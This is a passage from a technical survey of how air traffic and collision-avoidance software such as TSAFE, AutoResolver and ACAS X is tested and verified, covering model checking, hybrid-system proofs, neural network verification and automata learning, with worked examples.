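| 360 s | 70 s | 13 | 85 s | 3 |
| 420 s | 10 s | Not resolved | 25 s | Not resolved |
| 480 s | 0 s | Not resolved | 0 s | Not resolved |

As expected, Conflict A's resolution type changes once, when about two minutes remain. In most cases, the type changed only after a delay of at least a couple of minutes, but in some it changed much sooner.

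Conflict B is stranger because it disappears after one minute and returns after three, even though the aircraft keep to their original paths and waiting should only reduce the time to loss of separation. Dimjašević notes that several cases looked irregular in this way but gives no cause. The error might be in AutoResolver's conflict detection or, as with P4, in the wrapper.

Conflict B also reveals a gap in P1. After a 60-second delay, it should have been 385 seconds away, well within AutoResolver's range, yet AutoResolver offered no resolution. The four kinds of P1 failure that the researchers reported do not include missed conflicts. The monitor evidently counted only the conflicts that AutoResolver detected, so the two runs in which conflict B disappeared satisfied P1 vacuously. Because the wrapper sets the aircraft on course to lose separation, a further property could use that information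 to require that a conflict stay on the list as long as no aircraft changes course.

### Grouping results by clustering

Checking properties can only reveal problems that somebody thought to describe. In their 2011 study of TSAFE, Giannakopoulou, Bushnell and colleagues also analysed large sets of test results by clustering, a statistical method that groups similar runs without any information about which ones are correct.

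Gundy-Burlet, Schumann and colleagues describe how NASA applied clustering to simulated flights of a small prototype lunar lander in *Parametric Analysis of a Hover Test Vehicle Using Advanced Test Generation*. Engineers who inspect thousands of runs by hand tend to check only obvious features, such as whether each run met the requirements, and can easily overlook unusual behaviour.

The method treats the results as a mixture of classes. Each class k has a probability φₖ, and within it each recorded output follows a bell curve with its own mean and spread. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation starts with a guess at these values and repeats two steps:

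1. For each run with outputs x, it calculates the probability that the run belongs to class k, which is φₖfₖ(x) divided by the sum of φⱼfⱼ(x) over all classes j. Here fₖ(x) is the probability density of x in class k.
2. It uses these probabilities as weights to recalculate the size, means and spreads of every class.

The algorithm stops once the values hardly change. For example, suppose each run is classified by the smallest horizontal gap between two aircraft. 90% of runs belong to a class with a mean gap of 5.5 miles and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the other 10% belong to a second class with a mean of 3 miles and a standard deviation of 1. A run with a smallest gap of 4.5 miles then has a 74% probability of belonging to the second class, a figure calculated without using the five-mile rule.

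Bell curves do not suit every output. For example, an ordinary bell curve treats headings of 359 degrees and 1 degree as far apart, although they are close. Changing the type of curve normally means rewriting much of the algorithm, so the team used AutoBayes, a NASA program that generates the code from a short description of the statistical model. In *Analysis of Air Traffic Track Data with the AutoBayes Synthesis System*, Schumann, Cate and Lee applied the same program to aircraft movement records.

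Clustering lets an engineer look at a few runs from each class instead of all of them, but the engineer still has to decide whether the behaviour in each class is acceptable. The classes depend on which outputs the engineer records and how many classes the model allows. A few faulty runs can go unnoticed in a large class if their recorded outputs look ordinary.

Gundy-Burlet and colleagues combined clustering with a method that does need a verdict on each run. They labelled as "best" the quarter of runs that landed closest to the target, then used a program called TAR3 to search for the settings that most increased the share of such runs. Only a few of the simulation's 24 parameters appeared in the results. When one parameter was in the lowest third of its range and another in the highest third, the share of "best" runs rose from 25% to 82%. With the first high and the second low, it was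 79%. Someone looking at either parameter alone could have missed this pattern, since both its low and high values appear among the best runs.

### Searching for sensitive regions

In *Validating an Air Traffic Management Concept of Operation using Statistical Modeling*, He and Davies studied which inputs most affected a version of TSAFE designed for the airspace around airports. They varied 14 configuration parameters in 2,467 tests, all based on one recorded encounter in which two descending aircraft lost separation. For each parameter, they calculated a standardised regression coefficient, which estimates how many standard deviations the output changes when the parameter changes by one standard deviation.

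Only three parameters had coefficients well away from zero: the minimum horizontal separation, the interval between checks and the choice of conflict-detection method. The choice of method for predicting flight paths had surprisingly little effect, but He and Davies caution that tests with more varied flights might give a different result. A parameter with a coefficient near zero could still have a large effect in one small part of its range, because the coefficient measures only the general trend.

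Their next experiment showed how small such a region can be. They added a constant error of up to 1,000 feet in either direction to each aircraft's recorded altitude, and plotted the predicted time to loss of separation against the two errors. The time kept its normal value almost everywhere, but changed abruptly in an area of about 125 by 125 feet. The plot measures 2,000 by 2,000 feet, so a random pair of errors has about a 1 in 256 chance of falling in this area, and a grid with a point every 250 feet could miss it completely. He and Davies recommended studying the area further, but did not determine whether the software was wrong there.

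## What can be proved about keeping aircraft apart?

A proof is about a mathematical model, and the people who build the model decide what to leave out. One model of air traffic software describes only who may give a pilot orders, without positions or speeds, while another includes the equations of motion of two aircraft.

### Model checking the handover of control

Under the Automated Airspace Concept, a pilot can receive instructions from TCAS, TSAFE and the controller, who also relays instructions from AutoResolver. Pilots must follow TCAS before TSAFE, and TSAFE before the controller. Engineers had tested each system separately, but nobody had formally examined how the systems work together. Zhao and Rozier spent about 100 hours interviewing the designers and turned the English description of the protocol into a state machine for NuSMV, an open-source model checker.

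Their model includes three aircraft, which the researchers and designers judged enough to produce every important combination of events. One part of the model represents the outside world and can raise alerts in any order. The model has 97 yes-or-no variables, which record, for example, whether a pilot has received a command from TSAFE. These variables have about 1.6 × 10²⁹ possible combinations, or states. That is too many to list, so NuSMV stores sets of states in a compact form. It starts with the initial states and keeps adding those one step away until it finds no new ones.

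Zhao and Rozier checked twelve groups of properties. Seven came from the design document and tested whether the model matched it. The other five expressed what the designers expected of the protocol:

| Expected behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Every TSAFE alert eventually ends | Holds |
| TSAFE eventually returns control to the controller | Holds |
| TSAFE and the controller never control an aircraft at the same time | Holds |
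| After TSAFE takes over an aircraft, its pilot does not carry out the controller's commands | Fails |
| Pilots carry out older TSAFE resolutions before newer ones | Fails |

In the counterexample to the fourth property, TSAFE detects an urgent conflict between aircraft 1 and 3. It takes control of both but sends a manoeuvre only to aircraft 3. Just before the takeover, the controller sends a command to aircraft 1. Its pilot has heard nothing from TSAFE and follows the controller's command, which may lead back into the conflict even though everyone has obeyed the rules. To prevent this, the designers required TSAFE to send "hold current route" to an aircraft that does not need to manoeuvre.

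The fifth property fails when a TCAS alert interrupts a pilot before they carry out a TSAFE resolution. Meanwhile, TSAFE computes a new resolution that involves only the other aircraft. After following TCAS, the pilot returns to the old TSAFE resolution, unaware that it has expired. The designers added a message to cancel expired resolutions.

Checking the full model took more than nine hours, too long for designers who wanted to try out changes. Zhao and Rozier made a simpler version by deleting the rules for how the aircraft variables change, so that these variables can take any value at each step. Every run of the full model is also a run of the simpler one, so any property that holds on all runs of the simpler model also holds on the full model. Checking the simpler model took half an hour. Five properties failed on it, but three of them held on the full model, so their counterexamples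 were false alarms.

The property "every alert eventually ends" almost passed vacuously, because the researchers had told NuSMV to consider only runs in which the TSAFE alert is off infinitely often. Any system satisfies the property under that condition. They found the mistake with a separate check for formulas that can never be false, and replaced the condition with a weaker one.

The proofs also assume that no message gets lost, that people do their jobs correctly, that at least one system detects every conflict, and that every resolution works. The last assumption includes property P4, that no resolution causes a more imminent conflict, so Dimjašević and Giannakopoulou's later tests of AutoResolver examined an assumption of the protocol proof. The model also has no clock, so it cannot show whether a "hold current route" message arrives in time.

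### Proving that an advisory is safe

Like TCAS, its planned successor ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Both systems aim to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Proofs about ACAS X therefore concern the last layer of protection, not the five-mile separation rule.

ACAS X relies on a large precomputed table. For each situation, it gives every possible advisory a score that weighs the risk of a collision against the nuisance of an alert. In flight, the system interpolates between nearby entries and chooses the advisory with the best score. The optimisation that produced the table trades some safety for fewer alerts, so it does not guarantee that each advisory is safe.

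In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) first worked out where each advisory is safe, proved it, and then compared the result with the table.

Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Let r be the horizontal distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), h its height relative to the pilot's own aircraft, and c the closing speed. Let n(t) be the height the pilot's aircraft has gained after t seconds if the pilot complies as weakly as the model allows. The intruder is in the safe region if, at every time t ≥ 0,

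|r − ct| > 500 feet or h < n(t) − 100 feet.

So at every moment, either the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or the intruder is more than 100 feet below. Checking the weakest response is enough, because a pilot who climbs harder ends up higher above the intruder.

An aircraft that starts at vertical speed v and accelerates at a rate a toward a target speed u has climbed vt + at²/2 after time t if it is still accelerating, and ut − (u − v)²/(2a) once it has reached the target speed. The model assumes an acceleration of at least a quarter of g (about 8 feet per second squared). If the aircraft and an intruder are flying level at the same height and the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft is 100 feet above the intruder after 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if the two aircraft will take longer than that to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

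A delay in the pilot's response changes this figure a great deal. The model lets the pilot accelerate in the wrong direction, at up to a third of g, before responding. The pilot's aircraft may need 17 seconds to get 100 feet above the intruder with a three-second delay, and almost 30 seconds with a five-second delay. The model allows a delay of five seconds for most advisories and three seconds for those that strengthen an earlier one.

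The proof treats the encounter as a hybrid system, one that combines sudden events, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion. In simplified form, the theorem is:

(init ∧ L) → [((choose an advisory that satisfies L, or keep the current one); accelerate; fly)*] no collision

L is the safe-region condition, and "init" covers simple facts, such as that the closing speed is not negative. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star lets the steps repeat any number of times. The proof works because L is an invariant, which means that it holds at the start and each round preserves it, and because there is no collision whenever L holds. The researchers checked the proof with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. A theorem prover verifies each logical step, so it can handle infinitely many speeds and distances, which NuSMV cannot list as states. But people have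 to find the invariant and guide the proof.

L is awkward to evaluate billions of times because it refers to every future moment. The team derived a set of inequalities that use only the current distance, height and speeds, and proved that they are equivalent to L. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the two formulations as an example of how to carry a safety proof over to a rewritten model without repeating all the work.

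### Where the table and the proof disagree

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the table with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. With a three-second delay, about 15 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was not provably safe but another advisory would have been. With no delay, 2.4% of the points were counterexamples.

The other 97.7% include points where no advisory is provably safe, for instance because the aircraft are already too close. The figure is also a poor guide to how often ACAS X gives bad advice in flight, because the grid is finer where danger is greater and real encounters are not spread evenly over it.

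In one counterexample, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 180 feet per second. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, while the intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both keep these rates, the pilot's aircraft will be about 1,000 feet above the intruder when they pass 22 seconds later. But ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off after gaining another 155 feet, the intruder descends 1,111 feet, and they pass only about 67 feet apart vertically. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began improving.

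Many of the 15 billion cases may be false alarms, because in the model the pilot follows an advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can correct it a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore adds regions for advisories that are safe if a suitable correction follows.

The comparison can also miss dangers. Between grid points, interpolation may select an advisory that is not the best at any of the surrounding points, so even a perfect result on the grid would not prove the whole table safe. The comparison also did not include the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground or to coordinate with another equipped aircraft.

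The proof assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that never turns or changes its vertical speed, and a pilot who does not turn. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes the assumption about the intruder by treating the two aircraft as players in a game, each free to make its own decisions. A safety proof must then show that the pilot has a winning strategy against any manoeuvre the model allows the intruder.

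### Calculating the probability of a collision

A safe region depends on a firm limit to the pilot's delay. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, made the delay random instead. In their model, a pilot who receives a new advisory to climb or descend has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to follow it. The chance that the pilot has not responded after five seconds is (5/6)⁵, or about 40%, so the pilot would often respond too late for the proof by Jeannin and colleagues to apply. The intruder's vertical speed also varies at random.

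The two researchers rebuilt an earlier version of ACAS X from its developers' publications and studied it. Each state of the model consists of the height difference between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous advisory, the pilot's response and the time left before the aircraft pass, up to 40 seconds. The original grid has 4.8 million states.

The calculation runs backwards in time. At zero seconds, the probability of a near mid-air collision is one if the height difference is within 100 feet and zero otherwise. One second earlier, the probability in each state is the average of the probabilities in all the states that could follow, weighted by how likely each state is. After 40 rounds, the program has a probability for every starting state. This method captures very rare events, which a simulation could easily miss.

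For the worst starting state, the probability was about 7 in 10,000. For runs in which the pilot always responds immediately, the highest probability was 2.3 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower. Almost all the remaining risk in the model therefore comes from pilots who respond late or not at all.

The analysis also found states in which ACAS X gives no advisory although a collision is imminent, such as when both aircraft are flying level at almost the same height with less than about 12 seconds left. The chance of reaching a state where the system gives no advisory despite a substantial collision risk was at most 0.3%. In another run, ACAS X advised the pilot to climb, cancelled the advisory, and a second later advised the pilot to descend. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suspect that the scoring encourages this, because it penalizes a direct reversal more than cancelling one alert and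 starting another.

These probabilities are exact for the model but depend on its grid. The average risk over a set of encounters chosen to make collisions likely was 4.9 in 10,000 on one grid and 2.9 in 10,000 on a much finer one. A simulation without a grid gave about 2.5 in 10,000. The developers also compute the table itself on a grid. With the same penalties, tables computed on finer grids gave fewer alerts but led to more near mid-air collisions.

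### Verifying neural networks

ACAS Xu is a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate its score table using much less memory. These networks, which give advice to turn, became a standard benchmark for verification tools, but they are not the fielded system. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou describe the table as the part of ACAS X meant for deployment, so a proof about the networks does not carry over to the table.

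Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It produces a score for each of five advisories, and the lowest score determines the advice. One of the benchmark's ten properties, φ₆, requires the network to keep advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away. MathWorks describes it for two aircraft at the same height, with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory and more than 12,000 feet between them. In symbols:

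for every x in X: y₁(x) < yᵢ(x), for i = 2, 3, 4, 5.

Here y₁ is the score for "clear of conflict", and X is the set of inputs in which the distance is above the limit and the angles and speeds lie in fixed ranges.

To verify φ₆, a program has to show that no input in X breaks the inequality. Each neuron in the network adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If the sign of every z is known, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can decide the property. But each network has 300 neurons, so there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of signs, too many to check one by one.

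Modern tools avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose a network with two neurons computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so simple bounds show only that y is at most 2. The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive or zero, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and y = −x. In both cases, y is at most 1. Larger networks require many rounds of bounding and splitting, but a good bound can settle a case without splitting all its remaining neurons.

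In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which adapted a classic linear programming method to postpone splitting until it was necessary. Its checks on ACAS Xu took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. These problems applied four properties to all 45 networks and six others to one network each.

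The tools solved all 186 problems, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47, so a quarter of the requirements were not met. Even if all 186 properties had held, the aircraft might still collide, because each one concerns a single piece of advice from the network and not a whole encounter.

Verifying neural networks in general is still hard. One VNN-COMP benchmark is built from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem in logic. It turns each 3-SAT formula into a network that reaches a certain output only if the formula can be true. Any tool that could verify all such networks quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

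Verification tools can contain errors. In another benchmark, every network has a hidden counterexample, yet NeuralSAT reported 12 properties as proved and a tool called CORA reported 18. The published results show no penalty for these answers, and the organisers are considering scoring future answers against known solutions. On ACAS Xu, agreement between three separately developed tools is therefore stronger evidence than a result from one. Because of rounding, an input can also violate a property on one computer but satisfy it on another.

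The 2025 competition also included a drone problem, which was to prove that a neural network controller brings a quadrotor back to a stable state. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number that must fall as the drone moves. α,β-CROWN, the only tool with results on this benchmark, proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. The drone moves in only two dimensions, and a second small network approximates its physics, so the proof holds for the approximation. It does not address keeping two drones apart.

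### Turning proofs into tests

None of these proofs covers the software that a manufacturer installs in an aircraft, but the same techniques can produce tests for it. Dutertre, Rushby and colleagues point out in *Formal Verification and Automated Testing for Diagnostic and Monitoring Systems* that the counterexamples a model checker constructs can also serve as test cases. For example, an engineer might give the model checker the claim that a TSAFE alert never ends while more than a minute remains. The claim is false, and the counterexample is a run in which an alert does end with more than a minute remaining. That run includes the transition missing from the earlier example with 75% transition coverage.

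FastPACE, the tool that calculates weakest preconditions, applies a similar idea to ACAS X. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed the ACAS X specification for the FAA in the Julia programming language, and avionics companies write their own closed-source versions. According to *Semi-automated Test Case Generation for ACAS X Implementation Validation*, the official test suite has to reach all the code in the specification.

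Suppose the specification subtracts 20 seconds from the time remaining if the closing speed is above 500 knots, then issues an alert if the time is below 25 seconds. FastPACE would work backwards from the alert to find that the initial time remaining must be below 45 seconds if the closing speed is above 500 knots, and below 25 seconds otherwise. A constraint solver then finds suitable values, such as 600 knots and 40 seconds. Because the specification is a Julia program, engineers can run it to get the expected output and compare that with the product's output.

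Each additional "if" can double the number of cases in the condition, so 30 in a row could produce about a billion cases. FastPACE's developers therefore had to optimise the analysis, and they still ran into the limits of existing solvers.

Testing every part of the specification does not show that the advice it specifies is safe. Jeannin and colleagues call tests that only follow each path through the program "hopelessly insufficient" for ACAS X, because its key decisions come from numbers in the table. A product could pass every FastPACE test and still advise the pilot in the head-on example to stop climbing, exactly as the specification requires. Jeannin and colleagues therefore sorted their counterexamples into categories and turned them into simulation tests, which concentrate on situations where the table's advice may be wrong.

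## How does automata learning produce a model and tests from a running system?

Zhao and Rozier needed about 100 hours of interviews to build their model of the handover protocol. Automata learning builds a model from experiments instead. A program feeds input sequences to a running system, records the outputs and infers a finite state machine that reproduces them. The method does not need the source code, so engineers can use it on components bought from a supplier. They can then check the learned model with a model checker or derive tests from it.

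Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, introduced L*, the algorithm on which many later ones build. It uses two kinds of query:

- A membership query runs one input sequence from the system's starting state and returns the output.
- An equivalence query compares a complete hypothesis, meaning a proposed state machine, with the system. The answer is either "equivalent" or a counterexample, an input sequence on which the two differ.

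L* keeps the results of its membership queries in an observation table. Each row represents an input sequence, each column represents a continuation, and each cell holds the output when the continuation follows the sequence. If two rows differ, their sequences must lead to different states, because some continuation produces different outputs after each. L* treats sequences with equal rows as leading to the same state until new evidence distinguishes them.

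The upper part of the table holds the sequences that define states. The lower part holds the same sequences with one more input. Before L* builds a hypothesis, the table has to meet two conditions:

- **Closedness:** every row in the lower part equals some row in the upper part. Otherwise, a transition would lead to a state that the hypothesis lacks, so L* moves the unmatched row to the upper part.
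- **Consistency:** if two upper rows are equal, they stay equal when the same input extends both sequences. Otherwise, the sequences lead to different states, and L* adds a column that separates them.

### Learning a lane-change manager

For example, a small program has three states (keep lane, wait for gap and change lane) and three inputs. A request (r) moves it from "keep lane" to "wait for gap", a free gap (g) moves it from "wait for gap" to "change lane", and "done" (d) returns it to "keep lane" once the car is in its new lane. All other combinations of state and input leave the state unchanged. The only visible output is the indicator, which is off in "keep lane" and on in the other two states. L* starts with only the list of inputs and access to the indicator's output.

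At first, the upper part of the table contains only the empty sequence, and the only column is the empty continuation, which means reading the indicator immediately. The indicator is off at the start and on after r. No upper row contains "on", so the table is not closed, and L* moves r to the upper part. It then runs rr, rg and rd.

| Part | Sequence | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | off |
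| Upper | r | on |
| Lower | g | off |
| Lower | d | off |
| Lower | rr | on |
| Lower | rg | on |
| Lower | rd | on |

This table is closed and consistent, and it gives a hypothesis with two states, "off" and "on". In this hypothesis, a request switches the indicator on and nothing switches it off. The equivalence query returns the counterexample rgd, after which the real manager has finished its lane change and the indicator is off.

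L* adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part of the table. The rows for r and rg both contain "on", but appending d gives "on" for rd and "off" for rgd. The table is therefore inconsistent, so L* adds d as a second column and fills the new cells.

| Upper sequences | Lower sequences | Indicator | Indicator after a further d | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty), rgd | g, d, rgdg, rgdd | off | off | keep lane |
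| r | rr, rd, rgdr | on | on | wait for gap |
| rg | rgr, rgg | on | off | change lane |

The table now has three different rows, and the second hypothesis matches the manager exactly. The whole process took 22 different input sequences and two equivalence queries. L* does not find the names of the states, so an engineer has to supply them.

Each counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, which never has more states than the smallest machine that reproduces the system's behavior. If that machine has n states, learning needs at most n equivalence queries. The number of membership queries grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples.

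These results assume that the same inputs always produce the same outputs and that the system returns to its starting state before every query. In *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (Frohme, 2019), a reset may mean restarting a whole hardware simulator, so Frohme's algorithm uses longer queries to reduce the number of resets. Most current tools learn Mealy machines, which produce an output for every input instead of a single yes or no at the end.

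### Replacing the equivalence query

In the example, someone who knew the manager's design answered the equivalence query. A real system can only run inputs and produce outputs. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that no finite set of tests can determine, for every possible system, whether the hypothesis matches it. If the longest test has N inputs, a system could match the hypothesis for N inputs and behave differently afterwards. For instance, a lane-change manager might ignore all requests after its thousandth lane change.

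Learning tools therefore replace the equivalence query with conformance testing. They generate test sequences from the hypothesis, run them on the system, and use the first mismatch as a counterexample. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe the classic recipe, the W-method. Each test joins three pieces:

1. a sequence from the state cover C, which contains a way to reach each state of the hypothesis
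2. any sequence of at most k + 1 inputs from the alphabet Σ, the set of all inputs
3. a sequence from the characterisation set W, which contains a way to tell any two states of the hypothesis apart

The test suite is T = C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W. If the system passes every test in T and has at most k more states than the hypothesis, the two are equivalent on all input sequences. If the system may have more states than that, passing does not prove equivalence.

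The two-state hypothesis shows why k matters. Its state cover consists of the empty sequence and r, and reading the indicator distinguishes its two states. With k = 0, the suite contains the same seven sequences as the first table, so the wrong hypothesis passes. The real manager has one more state, so k = 1 is needed. That suite has 22 sequences, and only rgd exposes the error.

The seven sequences also visit all three states of the real manager and use six of its nine transitions. State coverage is therefore 100%, even though a model with a missing state is consistent with every result. *Model Learning and Model-Based Testing*, by Aichernig, Mostowski and colleagues, describes a stricter criterion that Weyuker proposed in 1983, under which tests are adequate only if a program inferred from them is equivalent to both the tested program and its specification. The seven sequences do not meet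 this criterion.

The number of tests grows quickly with k, because an alphabet of size a has 1 + a + a² + … + a^(k+1) possible middle pieces. The table assumes ten inputs, a hypothesis with three states, three sequences in C and two in W. The number of tests is an upper limit, since some sequences can occur twice.

| k | Middle pieces | Tests | Time at ten seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 666 | 1.9 hours |
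| 3 | 11,111 | 66,666 | 7.7 days |
| 5 | 1,111,111 | 6,666,666 | 2.1 years |

Real software can easily have five more states than a hypothesis. If the lane-change manager also stores whether the car has a trailer, it may have six states instead of three. A second yes-or-no variable could raise the number to twelve. The guarantee would then require k = 9, and the tests would take about 21,000 years.

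Vaandrager and Melse found that the W-method and several related methods also catch every fault in a system whose states all lie within k inputs of a state that the sequences in C reach, which the methods' inventors had not shown. If one input sets each of the two extra variables, k = 2 is enough for the twelve-state manager. For a model of an internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, a suite with k = 2 covers systems with up to 9,309 states instead of 57. The guarantee still does not cover the manager that fails after a thousand lane changes. Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often the faults in real systems lie within a small k.

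Many testers choose sequences at random instead, which often works but can miss states that random inputs seldom reach.

Engineers can also use the results of learning as regression tests. In the example, they can store the 22 sequences with the observed indicator states and rerun them after each software update. These sequences include the complete suite for k = 0, so they reveal any change in behaviour if the new version has at most three states. But a learned model also reproduces the old version's mistakes, so Aichernig and colleagues describe having experts or a model checker validate it before it becomes a specification.

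### Black-box checking

Testers often want to know only whether a system breaks a particular rule, which may not require a complete model. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, in *Black Box Checking*, combined learning, model checking and conformance testing for this purpose in 1999. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. The learning algorithm builds a hypothesis.
2. A model checker checks whether the hypothesis satisfies the rule.
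3. If it does not, the tester runs the model checker's counterexample on the real system. If the system breaks the rule too, the tester has found a fault. If it doesn't, the hypothesis is wrong, and the learning algorithm uses the run to correct it.
4. If the hypothesis satisfies the rule, conformance tests compare it with the system. A mismatch corrects the hypothesis, and if there is none, the process ends without having found a violation.

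Suppose the rule for the lane-change manager is that the indicator must be off whenever r, g and d have just arrived in that order. The two-state hypothesis breaks this rule, and the model checker returns the violating input sequence rgd. When the real manager receives rgd, it turns the indicator off, so L* gets a counterexample to the hypothesis without any conformance tests. If a faulty manager had left the indicator on, the same run would have revealed the fault while the model was still incomplete.

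Every fault found this way is therefore real, at least for the inputs the tester sent. Finding no faults is weaker evidence, because it depends on the conformance tests in step 4.

Many projects run the model checker only once, on the final model. In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) measured how much earlier faults are found with black-box checking, which also runs the model checker on the intermediate hypotheses. They used 77 models of network protocols and embedded controllers. Where the full model could be learned, black-box checking needed on average 3.4% of the queries needed when only the final model was checked. The true reduction may be larger, because in most experiments learning stopped as soon as the model was correct, and testers of a real system cannot tell when that happens.

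The method also worked on systems too large to learn completely. In a set of 30 industrial controller models, it found 94% of the violations. One of these systems has 3,966 states, but hypotheses with an average of 29 states were enough to show that it breaks five of its 17 rules. On some of the simpler benchmarks, Pellen and colleagues also generated tests directly from the rules without learning a model. These tests found about 70% of the violations that black-box checking found, but they found many of those in only some of the repetitions.

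All these systems were simulations of models that earlier learning projects produced. The experiments therefore show how quickly the method finds known faults, but not how many faults the earlier projects missed.

When every test requires a vehicle simulation, conformance testing takes most of the time. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) reduces this time by also checking a stricter rule. If the real rule gives the system ten steps to react, the stricter one might allow only five. The hypothesis, which is the model learned so far, is more likely to break the stricter rule than the real one. If the real system obeys the stricter rule on the same inputs, a single run has exposed an error in the hypothesis. On a model of an automatic transmission, this made black-box checking up to 66% faster.

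### Turning continuous signals into a finite alphabet

The lane-change manager received a ready-made signal for a free gap, but real driving software receives distances and speeds. Shijubo and colleagues handle these values with two mappers. The input mapper assigns a fixed value to each letter of the input alphabet, and the output mapper turns the measured values into a list of true-or-false statements.

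For example, a tester might define "small gap" as 10 metres and "large gap" as 40 metres. The learning algorithm then never tries 25 metres. A manager that accepts gaps from 15 metres and one that accepts only gaps from 35 metres produce the same model, so a proof about this model doesn't cover gaps between 10 and 40 metres. The output statement "less than 2 metres from another car" is true at both 1.9 and 0.1 metres. Time also becomes coarser. If each letter lasts one second, no test contains a gap that closes after half a second.

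A coarse output can also hide states. Suppose a car starts at 80 km/h, each "accelerate" input adds 2 km/h, and the only output is whether the speed is above 120 km/h. The output first changes after 21 "accelerate" inputs in a row. With three possible inputs, there are about ten billion sequences of that length, so conformance tests could easily miss the change. If the output is the speed in bands of 10 km/h, it first changes after five inputs, and there are only 243 sequences of that length. The finer output makes the model larger but easier to find.

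Some algorithms adjust the alphabet during learning. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) labels transitions with conditions such as intervals. After trying gaps of 10 and 40 metres, such an algorithm might infer that the manager accepts gaps of 40 metres or more. If a counterexample shows that the manager also accepts 30 metres, the algorithm moves the boundary. But if the true limit is 27 metres, the next correction requires a test with a gap of 27, 28 or 29 metres. The algorithm no longer depends on the tester's choice of values, but it still depends on a good substitute for the equivalence query.

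### Current tools and faster algorithms

In *LearnLib*, Frohme, Howar and Steffen describe the open-source Java library LearnLib as of 2025, ten years after it won an award for research software. They list seven other learning tools that are no longer actively developed or have no stable release. The only other actively developed tool they know of is the Python library AALpy. LearnLib lets users combine various learning algorithms and conformance tests. For example, a user can first check a list of critical runs and then apply the W-method, with several copies of the system answering queries in parallel. LearnLib also includes black-box checking and a method that splits a group of inputs only when the system turns out to treat them differently.

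L#, a newer automata learning algorithm, stores results in a tree instead of a table. Two points in the tree are "apart" if the same input sequence has produced different outputs from them. L# collects points that are all apart from one another, so each must be a separate state. For every neighbouring point, L# then runs only the sequences needed to decide which of these states the point matches, whereas L* fills every cell of its table.

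Large alphabets remain a problem because each input must be tested in each state, even where most inputs make no sense. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, study systems that return only errors once one has occurred. Tests of such systems can stop at the first error, and engineers can also leave out inputs they already know cause errors. In a small example based on a secure internet connection, this reduces seven tests to one. The same idea can exclude physically impossible inputs, such as cars that teleport. In their experiments, Kruger and colleagues needed roughly ten times fewer interactions with limited prior knowledge, and several orders of magnitude fewer with detailed knowledge. If the prior knowledge is wrong, however, the shortened tests lose their guarantee, so the team mixes them with fuller tests when unsure of that knowledge.

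Other algorithms learn register automata, which can store a value and compare it with a later one. A lane-change manager would have to do this to check that a gap is still behind the same car. *Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning* (Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that needs significantly fewer tests than earlier ones. The benchmarks used to evaluate it include five widely used servers for encrypted communication.

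### Learning from recorded runs

All these methods are active, meaning the algorithm chooses the inputs. Passive learning uses existing recordings, so it does not need to control or reset the system. Aichernig and colleagues describe the usual approach, state merging. The algorithm arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, where sequences with the same beginning share a branch, and then merges points unless the data show that they differ.

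Suppose the only recording of the lane-change manager is r, g, d, with the indicator on, on and off respectively. The tree is a single branch with four points. Nothing in the recording distinguishes the point after r from the point after rg, so the algorithm merges them. It also merges the last point with the first. This leaves a two-state machine in which a request switches the indicator on and "done" switches it off.

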